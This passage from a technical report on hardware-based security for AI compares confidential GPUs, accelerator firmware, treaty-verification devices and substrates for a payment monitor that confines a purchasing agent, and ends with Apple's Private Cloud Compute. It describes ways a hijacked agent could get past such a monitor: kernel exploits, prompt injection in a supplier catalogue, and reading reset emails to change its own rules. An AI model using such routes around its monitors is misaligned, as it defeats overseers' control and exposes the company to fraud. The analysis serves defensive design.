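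| Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13% |

Much of the slowdown on one B200 comes from sending commands to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates one step of text generation with 181 commands. Confidential mode lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. The extra time per command adds up to about 2,172 microseconds, a little over half of the increase. When the program bundled all the commands into one, the step took 2,589 microseconds in confidential mode and 2,500 without it.

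Serving more requests together spreads this fixed overhead across them. That fits the result in *EnclaveX*, where the overhead on an H200 shrank as batches and inputs grew. The overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs rises with the amount of traffic, which explains why training slows down more.

Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so it is unclear whether the H100's losses are avoidable. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, measured speed but did not test security. Their measurements exclude start-up and attestation time.

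### A whole rack inside the boundary

The H100 does not encrypt the direct links between GPUs, so a confidential model spread over several H100s has to exchange data through the host. Blackwell encrypts these links. NVIDIA claims that the next generation, Vera Rubin, has the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. The NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the rack encrypts data in transit on every bus.

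NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that Vera Rubin was ramping into full production, and HotHardware reported in August that shipments had begun. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. The security claims for the rack come from NVIDIA, and there seem to be no independent tests yet.

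A boundary around a rack doesn't by itself separate the agent from the weights. According to Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026), NVIDIA designed the rack's main processors for agent work such as running Python programs. The purchasing agent's tools could therefore run in the same rack as the company's model, so they would still need their own virtual machine.

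### Native support or a bridge

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator in the boundary. With native support, the accelerator itself decrypts the data, isolates the computation and produces attestation reports. In the strictest form of native support, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the host passes on ciphertext that it can't read. NVIDIA's confidential mode uses the second approach, in which a protected environment on the main processor shares an encrypted channel with the GPU.

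Accelerators without these features can use a bridge instead. The machine's hardware or hypervisor can let only the processor's enclave reach the accelerator, for instance by reserving certain processor cores for that purpose. Another option is to treat the whole virtual machine as the enclave and attach the accelerator to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bridge isn't completely secure, because the data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted.

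In both designs, a loader program inside the boundary receives the key and decrypts the weights. The loader contains no secrets, so the model's owner, the cloud provider and the users can inspect it for code that would leak their data. The owner must withdraw the key from retired versions of the loader, or an attacker could start an old version with a known bug and use it to get the weights.

Where the key is kept matters as much as the enclave. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, but an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account there can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. The owner can instead run a key service on its own machine or inside the enclave. Either choice avoids the policy edit, but the owner must then build and secure the key service. A RAND report on securing weights effectively requires the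 key to stay in the enclave for the most dangerous models.

### Trusting only the accelerator

*GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, shows how to add native support to an accelerator that was sold without it. GuardAIn, formerly called Ascend-CC, is modified firmware for Huawei's Ascend 910A. It treats the entire host as hostile and needs no enclave on the main processor.

The host can normally read the accelerator's memory, so the weights and prompt are encrypted before the host copies them in. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory before decrypting anything. It encrypts the model's output before letting the host read the result.

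The host still runs the software that tells the accelerator what to compute. It could add a command that copies some of the weights into the output, or name an output area that overlaps the weights. GuardAIn rejects overlapping areas and checks the sequence of programs that make up the model. For programs B₁, B₂ and B₃, the model's owner computes

> MAC(MAC(B₁) || MAC(B₂) || MAC(B₃)),

where MAC is a short authentication code that requires a key shared by the owner and the accelerator. Adding, removing or reordering a program changes the result, and the accelerator then stops before it decrypts the weights.

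GuardAIn slowed a model of 125 million parameters by 0.91% and one of 8 billion by 0.028%. The slowdown is small because the accelerator decrypts the weights once and then processes only short prompts and replies. The host can still see the structure of the model's layers, and the design doesn't address side channels and serves only one customer at a time. The accelerator accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, Huawei, so customers can't add GuardAIn on their own.

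### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

Confidential GPUs and GuardAIn protect a model's owner from the machine's operator. A government or treaty partner may also want to restrict the owner, for example by limiting how large a model it trains. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a device for this called flexHEG. A guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering.

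In Petrie and Aarne's most robust design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the accelerator's data path and can block it. The processor then acts as a monitor, and the accelerator and its owner are untrusted. Petrie and Aarne set 25 requirements in six groups.

| Goal | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Guarantees about past and future work | General-purpose logic, access to the accelerator's data, accurate time, control over its use, automatic checks |
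| Security | Protection against non-invasive attacks, resistance to invasive ones, confidential and authenticated communication, confidential storage |
| Updates | Changes only with approval from parties named in advance |
| No backdoors | No hidden surveillance or control, no deliberate flaws, outside verification |
| Little burden | Low cost and power use, standard racks and cooling, little network delay, few false alarms, reliable hardware, easy proof of compliance, little disruption to developers |
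| Quick deployment | Ready at scale by 2027, works with different accelerators, can be added at short notice |

The kind of enclosure an accelerator needs depends on what its owner has promised. To verify past work, the enclosure only has to prevent anyone from tampering with many devices unnoticed. But a broken seal won't deter an owner who openly breaks an agreement, so a promise about future work needs an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone attacks it, much as the IBM 4758 erases its keys.

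Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give the best security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes 1 to 4 years and that older chips then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for leading AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Replacing the accelerator's network card with a flexHEG version would be quicker, but an attacker could disconnect the card more easily. New firmware could arrive sooner still, but someone with physical access might get the chip to accept a false version by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks the firmware's signature.

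A guarantee processor may also conflict with confidential mode. NVIDIA's current version of this mode stops other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly, so a plug-in guarantee processor couldn't inspect a confidential GPU this way unless NVIDIA changed the mode.

### Measuring at the network instead

Rival countries would have to agree that the guarantee processor's chip contains no hidden flaw. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, tries to avoid this requirement. In its design, neither side trusts a chip it didn't make domestically, even after inspecting it, and the evidence comes from the network cables.

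1. A simple device called a tap copies the traffic to and from a group of AI servers and computes hashes of it. It sends the inspector only the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic itself.
2. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator enters the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility.
4. Computers that each side trusts repeat the work and compare results. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the building.

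The operator also receives a copy of everything the tap sends, so it can recompute the hashes and check that they hide no secrets.

If a fraction *p* of the records breaks the rules, *n* random checks find at least one violation with probability

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

About 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation if the violation rate is 1%, and about 3,000 checks have the same chance if the rate is 0.1%, regardless of the data centre's size. Cankaya assumes a government that wants to cheat without being caught, so a good chance of detection may be enough to deter it.

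Random checks are much weaker protection for the weights, because the 32-byte key that decrypts them fits in a single record. If that is one record in a million, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. Even if the inspector finds the record, the key has already leaked. A guarantee processor could in principle block the transfer, if the transfer matches its rules.

Taps also cover only the sites where inspectors have installed them, while a guarantee processor stays with its chip wherever the owner moves it. But the processor is useful only if its enclosure can resist tampering by a government with physical access and plenty of time. That resistance is hard to count on, because attestation keys have been extracted with equipment costing under $1,000. Cankaya doubts that tamper protection without guards will stop such an attacker in the foreseeable future, and so requires constant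 monitoring of visitors, tap cables and radio emissions.

For a treaty between countries that distrust each other's chip makers, the taps seem the better choice, because builders could in principle use parts already on the market. Both designs are still proposals, and they partly overlap, since Petrie and Aarne also consider the network card a promising place for the guarantee processor. The purchasing agent's company needs neither, because it has no treaty partner to convince. It can put its own gateway on the inference server's only exit and limit how much text passes through.

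## One agent on each substrate, and on several combined

The purchasing agent's company must decide where to keep six things: the signing key, the limit, the payee list, the stop flag, the log and the spending counter. Suppose it runs the same monitor program every time and changes only the substrate. Four attackers may try to get past the monitor: a workload confined to its process, a workload that takes over its kernel, the host and its administrators, and someone with physical access.

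### Seven placements

On an ordinary kernel, all six are files that belong to the monitor's account, and a confined workload can't open them. The separate account is useful because agents, as Li and colleagues describe them, give every task access to all their tools with the same authority. An agent that is only comparing prices therefore has the same rights as one that is paying a bill. A workload with a kernel exploit defeats this design, and so do the host and a visitor who removes an unencrypted disk.

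On a CHERI processor, the monitor can run in the agent's process and keep working copies of the six items in its own compartment. The stored copies are still files, so the agent can reach them through system calls unless the company blocks those calls. Anyone who controls the kernel, including the host, also controls the counter. A visitor with physical access may get past the protection by causing faults in the chip. If seL4 runs beneath Linux, a workload that takes over its own Linux kernel gains nothing, but the host and the visitor are as dangerous as before.

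A hardware security module that signs whatever it receives holds only the key, so a workload that controls the kernel can still empty the account by having the module sign payments. If the company programs its rules into the module, the module also holds the limit, payee list, stop flag and counter. The log soon outgrows the module's memory, so the module keeps a hash of the latest entry and stores the entries on a disk. An attacker can delete the entries but can't alter them unnoticed. Neither kind of workload can defeat this design, the host can't either, and a physical attack is difficult. The module can't block actions that need no signature, such as sending an email.

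A TPM holds the key only until start-up, along with a number used to detect an old counter file. After start-up, the kernel alone protects all six items. Attackers who defeat the kernel therefore defeat this design too, but a thief who takes only the disk doesn't get the key.

An enclave on the agent's machine protects the key, limit, payee list, stop flag and counter in memory, and stores the log outside the enclave, as a security module would. The workload may control the kernel that delivers messages to the enclave, including the time and an employee's stop command. If so, the workload could report midnight early to reset the counter, or withhold the stop command. To counter this, the monitor can ask the bank for a signed time and rely on payment permissions that expire.

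Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) gives developers similar advice about Amazon's enclaves, which belong to a rented parent machine. Developers should assume that the attacker controls the parent's kernel, but they needn't worry about denial of service, because the parent can always shut its enclaves down. A shutdown doesn't harm the purchasing agent's company, because nothing can be signed without the enclave. An attacker can still bypass the enclave by using the saved login to the bank's website. Of the four attackers, only the one with physical access defeats the enclave's protection of the key itself, at least on current servers.

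In a single confidential virtual machine, the six items again belong to the monitor's account, and the host can't read them in memory. But a workload that takes over the guest kernel gets everything. Someone with an interposer can also get the key.

With two confidential virtual machines, the second holds the key, limit, payee list, stop flag and counter, and sends the log to an outside ledger. Even a workload that controls its own kernel needs a bug in the code that handles its network and file requests to reach this state. The host can't read the second machine's memory, but it can stop the machine or restore old files. The visitor with the interposer again defeats the design. The workload can still misuse services that the rules permit, such as the company's mail.

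### The seven obligations compared

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AMD, Intel, Arm and Amazon products together without specifying an attacker, which hides most of these differences. It also repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which the interposer attacks of 2025 contradict for Intel and AMD servers.

In the table below, the attacker is the workload. Each substrate gets credit only for what it contributes itself, so the TPM gets none for the kernel's file permissions. "Met if" means the obligation holds under a condition explained after the table.

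| Substrate | Exclusive state | Complete mediation | Authenticated change | Freshness | Safe interface | Checkable evidence | Defined failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Met if | Met if | Met if | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Capability hardware | Met if | Met if | Met if | Not met | Met if | Not met | Not met |
| HSM with the rules inside | Met | Met if | Met if | Met | Met if | Met if | Met if |
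| TPM | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met if | Not met | Met if | Met if |
| Enclave | Met | Met if | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met if | Met if |
| One confidential VM | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met if | Met if |
| Two confidential VMs | Met | Met if | Met if | Not met | Met if | Met if | Met if |

*Exclusive state.* The kernel must have no bugs that the workload can exploit. Capability hardware also needs system software that never leaks a capability for the monitor's memory. The TPM releases the key at start-up. In a single confidential virtual machine, the agent's pages and the monitor's have the same owner.

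For complete mediation, the kernel has to block the agent's other routes to the bank, and on capability hardware the workload must have no system calls of its own. The HSM and the enclave mediate only payments, and only if the bank refuses any order without their signature. Two virtual machines mediate all network and file traffic if the network policy blocks the bank's website.

*Authenticated change.* The kernel can identify employees if they use an account that runs none of the agent's tools. On capability hardware, the company can give staff a sealed entry point that the workload doesn't have. The HSM relies on an officer's smart card that the workload can't use, and the second virtual machine relies on an authenticated connection to its gateway. An enclave doesn't identify anyone, so the monitor inside it has to check signatures.

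For freshness, the HSM keeps the counter in its own memory. The TPM helps only if the monitor raises the TPM's number before saving its file. On the other substrates, the monitor needs an outside record to check that its saved state is current.

The monitor's programmer has to do most of the work of making the interface safe. Capability hardware limits the damage from a malformed request, but the monitor still has to reject invalid values, such as a payment of minus 400 euros. The HSM needs a small set of commands, and the second virtual machine needs sound code to handle its two devices.

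The HSM provides checkable evidence if it can certify its own program. The other reports describe the software that started, and checking them requires a verifier with current reference values. The single virtual machine's report is the least useful because the workload may since have taken over the monitor that the report describes.

*Defined failure.* If the company ties the key's release to the measurements, a TPM or a single confidential virtual machine keeps the wrong software from getting the key, but this protects only startup. The HSM, the enclave and the second machine sign nothing while they are down, but permissions need to expire in case someone withholds a stop command.

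The HSM and the enclave are good at holding state. The kernel and the second virtual machine mediate, because they control the workload's access to files and the network. The TPM mainly provides evidence. Only the HSM, the enclave and the pair of virtual machines can hold state, mediate and provide evidence, and each has a large gap. The HSM and the enclave mediate only payments. The enclave and the two virtual machines accept old files, and the virtual machines also depend on a second Linux kernel. The single confidential virtual machine does worst, though its makers designed it to protect against the host, not the workload.

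### A combined design

The company can assign each job to the part that does it best.

1. A hardware security module in the office holds a root key whose public half the bank knows.
2. The monitor's machine uses measured boot, and a key server beside the module checks its report.
3. Each morning the monitor creates a new payment key. If the report is right, the module signs a certificate for that key, valid until midnight.
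4. The agent runs in a separate virtual machine whose only exit leads to the monitor's.
5. Inside the monitor, capabilities separate the code that reads requests from the code that checks, signs and logs them.

The fifth part matters if the request reader has a bug. The reader holds capabilities only for its own buffer and for calling the checker. An attacker who takes it over can therefore submit requests, which the agent could do anyway, but can't reach the payment key. No commercial server seems to offer both CHERI and confidential virtual machines, so for now the company would have to separate the monitor's parts with ordinary processes or with seL4.

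If the agent's machine also runs the company's model on a separate GPU, the design needs another attestation report. Forough and colleagues note that Arm's attestation doesn't natively extend to the GPU's memory.

The bank pays an order because the payment key has a certificate from the root key. The module issued that certificate because the key server accepted a report about the monitor. The monitor signed because the request fitted rules that an administrator chose. Each step relies on the one before it, so the whole arrangement fails if any step does.

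Suppose, with invented figures, that the module, the measured boot, the separation between virtual machines and the monitor's code each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, while the administrator's login has a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that something fails is

> 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 13.5%.

A module that fails a tenth as often reduces this to 12.8%. A login that is a tenth as likely to be stolen reduces it to 4.9%.

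The damage also depends on which part of the system fails. As before, assume the company has 80,000 euros in its account and takes three days to notice an attack. A workload that takes over only its own kernel can spend at most 2,000 euros, all with approved suppliers. If it then takes over the monitor's machine through a bug in the file service, it can use that day's payment key to sign a single order for 80,000 euros. The module's strong case doesn't help, because the order never passes through the module.

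The company can fix this by dropping the daily key and having the module sign each order. Suppose the module keeps its own running total and caps it at 1,000 euros a day, while the monitor keeps the ordinary limit of 500 euros and the payee list. A hostile monitor can then spend at most 1,000 × (3 + 1) = 4,000 euros, though it can choose the payee.

### Changing the rules with a stolen login

A thief may not need to break any of these parts. Suppose someone uses the finance manager's stolen login at two in the morning to add a new payee and raise the monitor's limit to 80,000 euros. The monitor accepts both changes because the finance manager is entitled to make them. The measured boot is correct, no capability leaks and the agent's virtual machine has no extra exit. The monitor still meets the definition of non-bypassable, since it made every change itself and its rules allowed each one.

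The workload itself might steal access to the manager's account. If the purchasing agent can read the mailbox that receives the manager's password-reset links, a hijacked agent can request a link and log in. The company's graph of the system therefore needs an arrow from the mailbox to the rules.

Airlock doesn't address this problem. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that rules and credentials arrive over an authenticated path and trust the user to choose the intended rules. Airlock's ledger does record every network and file policy that the monitor's machine loads. If the payment monitor also recorded its own rules there, an auditor could trace the theft to the rule change, but only after the money was gone.

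The module's ceiling still limits the loss to 4,000 euros, as long as nobody can use the stolen login to raise it. The company could require two officers, each with a smart card, to approve a higher ceiling. Two approvals through the central login service would be much weaker, because whoever administers that service can reset both passwords.

Loosening the rules can also be harder than tightening them. Any employee could set the stop flag or remove a payee at once, while adding a payee could require a second person and a day's delay. The company then couldn't pay an urgently needed new supplier on the same day. Abdollahi and colleagues mention Progent, a system for controlling agents' permissions, which similarly can narrow permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them.

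### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

To protect against stolen administrator credentials, Apple removes administrators' access to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI models for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that administrators of ordinary cloud services can usually open a remote shell during an outage, and that criminals such as ransomware operators try to steal their credentials for that reason.

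PCC combines several of the parts described above.

- Secure boot allows a server to run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add code while it runs.
- The server has no remote shell or debugging tools, and only predefined logs and performance figures can leave it.
- Apple publishes the hashes of all the server's software in an append-only log, and releases the software itself for inspection within 90 days.
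- The user's device checks a server's attestation against this log and encrypts its request only for servers that match.

An intruder who gets an Apple administrator's password therefore has nowhere useful to log in. Someone who got a malicious release signed would also have to put it in the public log. Researchers could find it there, but they might find it late because Apple can publish the software weeks after the log entry.

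The server's keys are in Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, this part is meant to keep sensitive data secure even if an attacker takes over the main processor's kernel. Despite its name, the Secure Enclave is closer to a small security module than to an SGX enclave.

Apple designed PCC mainly to resist its own staff and a skilled outsider with physical access to a server. It takes detailed images of the hardware before sealing each server and activating a tamper switch. Apple also assumes someone may still break into a few servers, so it makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to those servers. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each request is encrypted for only a small group of servers.

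Apple also plans for attacks by users who send hostile requests. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists a reward of up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges. Apple gave particular attention in its design to the software that reads requests, and a monitor's request reader should get the same attention.

Outsiders have confirmed part of this. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol, but that the servers skipped some of the documented checks on the tokens that entitle a device to use the service. Researchers also can't rebuild the software from source code to confirm that the software matches its source.

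Apple (2026) published a report in which Ernst & Young examined management's claims about the controls over PCC's provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026. Such an audit covers procedures that a phone can't check.

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open alternative to Apple's service and objects that Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware. If a dishonest insider at Apple misused server certification, users would have no independent check. OpenPcc relies on attestation from Intel and NVIDIA instead, so the operator doesn't vouch for its own machines.

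A newer version of PCC partly meets this objection. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in 2026 that some requests would run on Google's cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For components that could leak user data, at least two independent vendors must support the attestation. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys, away from outside input. Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

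### PCC with the model as the suspect

The Google version also handles requests in which the model uses tools. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, the table of contents of Apple's security guide now lists an agent that coordinates tool calls across servers and another that keeps limited state between requests. The purchasing agent's question therefore also applies to PCC.

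Apple's five core requirements restrict what Apple and intruders can learn about users, but not what a model may do with a tool. Suppose the purchasing agent ran on PCC and a supplier's catalogue contained an instruction to pay a fraudster. The server would pass attestation, the software would match the public log and nobody at Apple could read the request. The fraudster would still be paid if the payment tool accepted the model's order. *OpenPcc* explicitly excludes prompt injection from its threat model.

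The same privacy rules leave several of the seven obligations unmet. PCC deletes user data after each request, so the company would have to keep its counter elsewhere and protect it from rollback there. It would also need its own payment log, because PCC's public log shows which software ran but not what a model did with it. A record of every tool call would help an investigator, but it would also keep the personal data that Apple has promised to delete.

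Authenticated change is stronger, since users' devices reject unlogged software. But the guide's table of contents mentions settings that can change while a server is running. A verifier would need to know whether any of these settings affects which tools the model can use, because settings loaded after the measurement caused a serious flaw in WhatsApp's service.

Apple does treat the agent as a risk in Xcode, its programming tool. It describes user permission prompts and lists of allowed tools, which are meant to stop the agent from freely taking sensitive actions. These controls address the right attacker, the agent itself, but whether a hijacked agent could get around them depends on where the checks run.

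The purchasing agent's company can apply PCC's client-side checking to the agent's rules, with the bank as the client. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest a similar check for a booking website, which could verify that a request comes from an agent confined under a known policy. The company would publish the hash of every new set of rules in a log that its accountant and bank can read. The module would add the hash of the current rules to each order it signs, and the bank would refuse any order whose rules had been in the log for less than a day. A thief who changed the rules would then have to wait a day for the first payment, and the accountant could cancel the change before then.
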